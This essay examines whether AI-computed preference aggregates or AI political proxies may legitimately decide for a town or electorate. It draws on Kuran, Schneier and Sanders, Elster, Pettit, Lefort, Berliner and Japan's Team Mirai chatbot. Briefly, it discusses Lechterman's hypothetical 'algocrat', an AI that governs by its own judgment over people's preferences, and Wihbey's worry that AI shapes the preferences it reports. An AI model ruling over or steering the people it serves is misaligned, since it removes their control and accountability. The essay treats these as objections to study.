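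Suppose the town's largest employer is sponsoring the sports hall, and five residents at a public meeting privately oppose it. The first will object once one other person has, the second once two others have, and so on up to the fifth, who needs five. None of them will object first, so the hall appears to have no opponents. If a newcomer objects, the first resident joins her, then the second does, and so on until all six have objected. But if the first resident had needed two others to object first, the newcomer would have stood alone. Kuran used this kind of process to explain why the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many people who had wanted it.

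An anonymous survey can show each opponent that others agree with her, as the newcomer did. Public support for the hall may collapse after the council publishes the results, much as it would if residents were following the majority. But here the private preferences existed before the survey, so the collapse is evidence for claim 1.

The council could compare anonymous answers from before and after publication to tell whether the report changed people's minds or led them to state views they had been hiding. Public statements should change in either case, but anonymous answers should change only if people changed their minds.

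A *list experiment* protects people better than a promise of anonymity, which some may not trust. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same three plus "I oppose the sports hall". If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% oppose it, though nobody can tell who they are. A language model that learns from signed comments has no such protection against falsification, so it could predict every public statement correctly and still misjudge what the town's residents privately want.

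Hidden preferences may change, however. Kuran argues that people who conceal a view also stop giving the arguments for it. A new generation that has never heard those arguments can then come to sincerely support a policy its parents only pretended to support.

### Measuring a preference at a particular time

All this evidence is compatible with preferences being measurable. A patient has a blood pressure even though it varies during the day and may rise because a nurse is taking it. Doctors record when and how they measured it, and repeat the measurement if necessary. A council could likewise report that 45% of a random sample supported the hall on 3 May, before it had published any figures.

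This reply correctly holds that a change in preferences doesn't by itself show there was nothing to measure. Under Claim 1, people have a preference before anyone asks, but they need not keep it afterwards. Whether they have one on 3 May is a separate question, and the evidence about wording and framing is still relevant to it. But the reply replaces "what the town wants" with a series of dated figures, and the council has only one rail yard to develop. It must decide whether to act on what residents wanted before the report, after it, or after a weekend of discussion.

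Doctors can usually choose between kinds of reading by checking which best predicts what they care about, such as the risk of a stroke. The council can't choose between forecasts this way, because in the sports hall example a forecast of 35% and a forecast of 65% would each predict the vote perfectly, whichever was published.

Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, warns that if AI shapes the preferences it is supposed to match, alignment becomes "AI aligning with itself". He wants to protect what he calls organic human thought, meaning thought that machines haven't substantially shaped. But newspapers, neighbours and employers already shape residents' views before the consultation, and some of those influences may be worse than a well-designed chatbot. His warning is most convincing when one system both shapes the answers and reports them, because the system's own influence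 can then look like evidence that it was right.

The council can at least measure that influence. It could withhold the report and the writing assistant from a random group of residents until they had answered, then publish the two sets of results side by side. If the results agreed, the system's effect on the total would be small. If they differed, the council would know by how much, but not which set to follow. Asking residents whether they approved of the change would not settle this. Afterwards, they would judge it by the preferences it had produced, and beforehand, they might reject a change that would come from learning something.

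## Whether a computed result may speak for a population

Suppose the council's program accurately recorded every resident's preference, correctly combined the preferences by a rule the council had chosen beforehand, and found that the park wins. A councillor now proposes skipping the vote on the rail yard, arguing that the town has already decided. Whether she is right depends on claim 5, and a more accurate program wouldn't settle the question.

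### Forecasting, informing and binding

The council could publish the result as a forecast that the park would win a referendum with 56% of the vote. It could give the result to councillors to weigh against the cost of drainage and the length of the housing waiting list. Or it could adopt a rule that the town builds whichever plan the program selects.

A computed result used as a forecast has no authority over anyone. It only needs to be accurate, and a referendum would show whether it was. When the result informs a decision, councillors should give it some weight, but they still make the choice and have to defend it at the next election. Accuracy is most of what they need from it. A binding result takes effect without any further choice, so it needs the right to decide as well as accuracy.

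A computed result meant only to inform councillors can come to bind them in practice, without any change in the rules. If they have to explain themselves when they reject the result but not when they accept it, most will learn to accept it.

### The case for political proxies

A ballot conveys very little information, measured in bits, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. Choosing one of five parties conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the winners treat this as guidance on taxes, schools and policing for the next four years. A resident's ranking of the three rail yard plans can convey slightly more, log₂ 6 or about 2.6 bits, about a single site.

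The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins call ballots *lossy bottlenecks*, after the engineering term for a channel that loses information. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), Schneier compares voters to diners who order from a menu because the kitchen can't discuss dinner with each of them. An AI system could discuss policy with every voter, and then argue for detailed policies on her behalf.

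The lost information can matter a great deal. Suppose two parties, Red and Blue, disagree on three issues, and each voter backs the party she agrees with on most of them:

| Share of voters | Housing | Tax | Transport | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| 20% | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| 20% | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| 40% | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

Red wins the election by 60 to 40, yet 60% of voters prefer Blue's policy on each of the three issues. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If people had voted on each issue separately, Blue's policy would have won all three times. But majorities on separate issues can also contradict each other, as they did among the three judges.

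Few people have time to study hundreds of issues. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes an AI proxy that would do much of this work. It would learn a voter's views from her voting history and its conversations with her. On a new question, it would act without consulting her if it was confident of her position, and ask her if it wasn't. It could also check its guesses about her answers with her, which would show both of them how far to trust it. At first it might only advise her how to vote. Later it might vote on her behalf, and eventually millions of proxies might debate and pass laws together.

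The physicist César Hidalgo, who worked on the Brazilian experiment with digital twins, had proposed something similar in a 2018 talk. Each citizen would train a bot, and the bots would negotiate legislation with one another. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman explains in *The Perfect Politician* that this proposal challenges representation itself. If people elect politicians only because a whole country can't meet in one room, technology that overcomes this obstacle would leave no reason to elect them.

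In *Democracy on Mars 3*, Collins imagines designing a government for settlers on Mars and distinguishes an AI adviser from an AI representative. The adviser would help someone who wants both lower taxes and better schools work out how much of one she would give up for the other, but she would still vote on whatever options the ballot offered. The representative would help write the policies, so nobody could control the outcome by deciding what went on the ballot. Every citizen's representative could have equal bargaining power, which human legislators don't have. Collins also describes a more cautious version in which human politicians sign the laws and can veto them.

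Schneier and Sanders think proxies might most help people whom elections represent badly. Poorer people vote less often. A minority scattered across many districts may never elect anyone, and the US Senate gives a small state as many seats as a large one. If everyone had an equally good proxy, these inequalities might shrink. They also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations, although someone else would then have to decide which preferences those proxies should represent.

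Elected politicians also guess what people want, so guessing alone isn't enough reason to object to a machine doing it. Lazar and Manuali, who oppose using language models in formal democratic decisions, concede that politicians often represent people poorly and that a well-designed proxy could follow its owner's preferences more faithfully, but they intend their objections to hold even if proxies work.

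### Politics as a place where preferences form

In "The Market and the Forum" (1986), Jon Elster contrasted politics as a market with politics as a forum. A shopper's choices mostly affect herself, so she doesn't need to justify them. A citizen's vote helps decide what other people must live with, so they can reasonably expect her to defend it in terms they might accept, and having to do so may change her mind. A system that only collects private wants treats politics as a market, because it doesn't ask people to defend what they want.

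Jürgen Habermas gives public discussion a similar role. In the account of his work that Revel and Pénigaud use, people form opinions in cafés, unions, newspapers and protests, where nobody has to reach a decision. Parliaments and courts then turn public opinion into law and justify the law to citizens. Discussion matters at both stages, and a better count of opinions wouldn't replace it.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* goes further and argues that politics should shape citizens as well as produce decisions. In Athens, an assembly of citizens met about forty times a year, and a council of 500 men chosen by lot prepared its business. A few professionals could have decided more quickly, but most citizens would then have missed the experience of governing. Alexis de Tocqueville defended American juries on similar grounds. He thought judges made fewer legal errors, but jury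 service taught people to take responsibility.

A designer could try to answer Elster by building a proxy that predicts what a resident would think after a good debate. Suppose it correctly predicts that most residents would come to accept flats beside their gardens. If the council builds the flats without holding the debate, residents will still object, because the prediction hasn't changed their minds.

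Defenders of proxies can reply that elections don't form citizens very well either. Cosmos Institute agrees that modern democracies have mostly lost this function. Athenian democracy excluded women, slaves and foreigners, and only about 30,000 of the 250,000 to 300,000 people under Athenian rule had full political rights. An adviser that asked a resident hard questions about the rail yard might make her think about it more than a ballot paper would.

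That is a good defence of advisers, but it doesn't extend to proxies that decide. Cosmos Institute also accepts tools that make it easier to take part, such as one that puts a planning document into plain language, but it insists that people become citizens by sharing responsibility for real consequences. Elster helps explain why in his essay, where he argued that political participation educates people only as a by-product of trying to get a decision right. If a program made the decision and residents kept debating for the exercise, they would probably take the debate less seriously and learn less from it.

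Schneier and Sanders share much of this concern. In AI Frontiers, they worry that relying on proxies would weaken people's capacity for democracy, and that people who came to believe a proxy's account of their views might lose their own convictions. They suggest that societies may decide to let AI help people deliberate and build consensus, but do no more than that. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*, raises a related problem with laws proposed by citizens. AI makes these proposals cheaper to draft and promote, so people could vote on them more often but discuss each one less.

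### Why a correct guess is not a vote

Suppose the program correctly predicts that a resident called Ben would vote for the park. If he changed his mind in the polling booth for a reason that isn't in the data, an election would count his new choice, while the program would still count his old one. The two methods give the same result as long as he votes as predicted. But only the election gives him control over his vote, and he has that control even if he never votes differently from the prediction.

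Lazar and Manuali regard this kind of control as valuable in itself. When everyone can contribute equally to a decision, they are recognised as equals, give officials the authority to act for them and can hold those officials to account. The philosopher Philip Pettit likewise thinks citizens of a democracy must share control of the state equally. On his broader theory of freedom, a servant isn't free even if her master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. By the same reasoning, a contractor able to alter 20,000 proxies has power over the town even if it never does so.

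However, people often let others act for them. Shareholders appoint proxies, and some countries let a voter who is abroad name someone to vote in her place. A resident who chooses a proxy, can inspect its votes and can dismiss it has arguably used her control rather than given it up. Collins mentions *liquid democracy*, in which people can vote directly on some questions and delegate others. This reply applies only to residents who sign up, because the neighbour who never wrote to the council hasn't appointed anyone.

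General public support for the idea can't replace his consent. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Treating such a survey as authorisation assumes that survey results can bind people, which is the question at issue.

The people who lose also need a reason to accept the result. Everyone understands a majority vote, but Lazar and Manuali point out that when a language model writes a consensus statement, nobody can show the losing side how people's views led to it, and running the model again might produce a different statement. Someone could also have tampered with it. Revel and Pénigaud add that the rules for transferring power must be plain to everyone, and that everyone must know they are plain to everyone else.

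This objection is weaker against a simpler design. If each resident's proxy votes for one plan and the council counts the votes, the count is as easy to understand as any other. Only the step from a resident's views to her vote is obscure, and she can check her own proxy's vote. She can't check her neighbours' without ending the secret ballot. In an ordinary election she doesn't know why her neighbours vote as they do either, but she knows that they chose their votes themselves.

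Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that anyone could hold a language model accountable, since it has nothing at stake if its justification for a result is false. A defender can answer that residents should hold the council accountable for using the system, as they would for hiring a bad surveyor. But that works only if councillors accept responsibility for the result, which is harder to expect if the rules forbid them to reject it.

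Someone who values democracy only for its results might not care about any of this. Lechterman tests this view by imagining an "algocrat", an AI ruler that follows its own judgment about justice instead of people's preferences. If it reliably governed better than people could, he argues, anyone who judges political systems only by results would have to hand power to it. Defending democracy as a relationship between equals might not help, because a machine doesn't live among people as their social superior. Lechterman thinks the best remaining argument for democracy may be that people would feel alienated from a world they hadn't helped to make, but he admits it's unclear how much this should count.

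Authorisation probably counts for more when the stakes are higher. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more for the coercive power of the state than for a chatbot's conversational style. A council that let a program choose the colour of the park benches would wrong hardly anyone. If the program decided whose homes to demolish, the owners could object even if it had predicted the town's vote correctly.

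### Claiming to embody the people

The French philosopher Claude Lefort described democracy as a society in which the place of power is empty, meaning that politicians hold power for a time, but none of them *is* the people, and who the people are remains open to dispute. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon calls accounts of the collective will fictions that people need in order to govern themselves. Revel and Pénigaud draw on both to argue that if a ruler or a machine could perfectly embody what the people want, opponents of that ruler or machine would seem to be resisting their own will, and someone might silence them in the name of the people. They therefore worry more about a claim that rulers and the public agree perfectly than about visible disagreement between them.

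Suppose the town's tenants keep campaigning for housing after the council's report. They are opposing a decision if the report says that the council chose the park, but they appear to be opposing their own town if it says that the town wants the park. Publishing the claim that the town wants the park may also create some of the agreement it describes.

Revel and Pénigaud suggest that a group treat computed results as compasses that help it find its way, rather than as fixed markers of a route it must follow. Different consultations could then give different pictures of the town, and residents could argue about which was most useful.

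One reply is that elections encourage the same exaggeration. A party that wins on 2.3 bits of information from each voter often claims a mandate for its entire programme. A detailed computed result could refute such a claim, for instance by showing that most voters reject Red's policy on every issue. This strongly supports publishing results as information, particularly if the council publishes outcomes under several rules and not only the one that suits it.

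The lack of a definite collective will is also not enough to show that a computed result cannot legitimately bind people. Referendums bind people even though, as Riker emphasised, another fair rule might have produced another winner. Revel and Pénigaud therefore need further reasons to allow a binding vote but not a binding computation. They appeal mainly to transparency, equal control and accountability, which belong to the problem of authorisation. They add that if people regarded a system as more intelligent than themselves, nobody would feel qualified to contradict it. Voters can withdraw their support from a politician at the next election, but their deference to such a system might have no limit.

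If what the town wants is indeterminate, the council may still agree to be bound by the result of a particular rule, but it shouldn't describe that result as the will of the town.

### When rulers have no reason to listen

The political scientist Daniel Berliner, in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, questions whether poor information is the main problem. Officials sometimes misunderstand what people want, but they also ignore wishes they understand, because they face no consequences for doing so. Better data won't change this. A consultation can even make it worse by giving a decision the appearance of public support, which the policy expert Sherry Arnstein dismissed as "window dressing". *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Eubanks's (2025) review of *Rewiring Democracy* for *Nature*, identifies the underlying premise that democracy is an information system.

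In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, political scientist Henry Farrell explains the limits of this premise using Hanna Pitkin's distinction, from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), between giving information about people and acting for them. A representative sample of the public is like a map, which can be accurate without having authority over the land it shows. The public hasn't given the sample's members power, and they don't have to report back to it. Whoever convened them can ignore their conclusions when those are inconvenient.

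Farrell's example is OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals on democratic ways to set rules for AI systems. The experiments weren't meant to bind the company, "at least for now". They would cover questions such as when an AI system should criticise public figures but not, Farrell points out, who decides to release a new model or who gets the money. He and his co-author Hahrie Han see democracy as a way of moderating struggles over power and resources, and better measurements of opinion don't end those struggles.

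In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how people in the United States negotiated an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but they had to make room for patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. The compromise took a decade and didn't fully satisfy everyone. A survey could have collected everyone's preferences in a week, but the patients would have had no part in the negotiations.

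Defenders of consultations can point out that information sometimes changes what officials do. Berliner accepts that citizens' contributions can reveal new problems and ideas, for example when a city tries to resolve residents' complaints. A published result may also change officials' incentives. Once a council has reported a housing shortage, for example, councillors can't claim that nobody told them about it, and their opponents can quote the report at the next election.

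Advocates of proxies go further and propose making the result binding, so that officials can't ignore it. But this answer to the objection about power makes the other three harder to meet, since they are strongest against binding results. The council could compromise by giving the result some legal force without making it decisive. For instance, a result against the council's policy could require a public reply within thirty days or trigger a referendum. Berliner's problem would then arise when the council decides whether to adopt such a rule, because councillors who don't want to listen have little reason to do so.

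### Team Mirai's chatbot

The Japanese party Team Mirai ("Team Future"), which the software engineer Takahiro Anno founded in May 2025, used AI to consult people before the lower house election of 8 February 2026. In the first version of its manifesto, *政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版* ("policy manifesto, explained by theme"), the party invited readers to chat with an AI system to ask about the party's policies and propose changes.

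*The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the party's chatbot had received nearly 39,000 questions and almost 6,200 suggestions. Sanders and Schneier (2026) interviewed Anno and give figures of more than 38,000 questions and more than 6,000 suggestions in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*. The two accounts agree, but both sets of figures probably come from the party.

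The party won 11 of the 465 seats and, according to Asia Times (2026), 3.97 million votes, or 6.9% of valid votes. Even if each suggestion had come from a different supporter, the contributors would have made up less than 0.2% of the party's voters. They also chose to take part, so their suggestions can't show what the party's voters wanted, let alone what the Japanese public wanted.

The clearest evidence of how the party used the suggestions concerns the consumption tax. Other parties wanted to cut or suspend the tax on food. According to Sanders and Schneier, Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions from the public, and the party itself decided to keep the tax while offering families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. Neither they nor The Star reports how many suggestions favoured a tax cut, so it's unclear whether the party was following the people who wrote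 in or overruling them.

The suggestions therefore only informed the party, which wasn't bound by them and didn't use them to forecast the election. Voters then accepted or rejected its programme on ordinary ballots, so the chatbot's results didn't need any authority of their own.

Individual suggestions sometimes had an effect. *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports that Anno accepted 87 changes to his platform when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, although some were technical. One user saw a proposal adopted within a day. The first version of Team Mirai's manifesto later attracted about 9,700 suggestions. Contributors who can see what happened to their proposals have some protection against a consultation held only for show, but answering each person properly gets harder as the numbers grow.

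The 2026 chatbot received about six questions for every suggestion, and it answered them by explaining the party's own policies. It was therefore a campaign tool as well as a consultation, and its answers may have changed some people's views before they made a suggestion. The election result also doesn't show that the chatbot won votes. The Star cites analysts who give much of the credit for the result to the party's unusual position on the tax.

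A new party looking for voters has a reason to respond to suggestions. Sanders and Schneier report that the governing Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to start using Team Mirai's app for explaining and researching bills. The governing party's use of the app should be a better test of Berliner's argument, because a party already in power has less need to act on what people tell it.

### Consent, correction, a published rule and a final vote

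Supporters and critics of these systems propose several of the same safeguards. Each helps with some of the objections:

| Condition | Formation | Authorisation | Indeterminacy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a proxy | No | Mostly, for those who consent | No | No |
| Right to correct one's entry | Slightly | Partly | No | No |
| Published rule | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Public reply from officials | Slightly | Partly | No | Partly |
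| Human vote at the end | Partly, if people debate first | Mostly | Mostly | Only if officials must obey it |

Schneier and Sanders imagine voters authorising their own proxies, and Revel and Pénigaud regard informed consent as the basis of political legitimacy. But requiring consent weakens one of the best arguments for proxies, which is that they could represent people who rarely vote. Those people may also be the least likely to set up a proxy, in which case the result would still underrepresent them. If the council gave everyone a proxy unless they refused, it would include more people, but many of them would not have consented.

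Both papers also propose that people be able to check how a system has represented them. This gives Ben back some of the control he would have in a polling booth, and it may make him think about the question. But if a legislature held 500 votes a year and he spent two minutes checking each prediction, he would need nearly 17 hours a year. He could check only the predictions in which his proxy had low confidence, but then he would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. The choice-blindness experiments also showed that people can look at a mistake without noticing it.

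A published rule lets the losing side check the count, which Lazar and Manuali demand of a fair procedure. It also helps with indeterminacy by showing that the result depends on a rule. But a rule for counting views doesn't oblige anyone to act on them, so officials should at least have to say publicly what they did with the result and why. Collins suggests that AI representatives could explain decisions to the people they represent, but an explanation means more when it comes from someone voters can remove.

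A final human vote meets more of the objections than any other condition, though it matters who votes. In Collins's cautious version, politicians approve or veto what the AI representatives have written, so someone remains accountable. But if the politicians approve everything, the program's result is in effect binding. Lazar and Manuali would use language models only before the formal decision, to help people find information and discuss it.

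For the rail yard, the council could use the program to find points of agreement and draft a fourth plan. It could then publish the draft, let residents argue about it, and hold a referendum. The residents would have made the choice themselves under a rule they knew in advance, even though the referendum wouldn't reveal a collective will that existed before it. The neighbour who never wrote in could vote too, or stay at home, and nobody would have to guess which plan he wanted.
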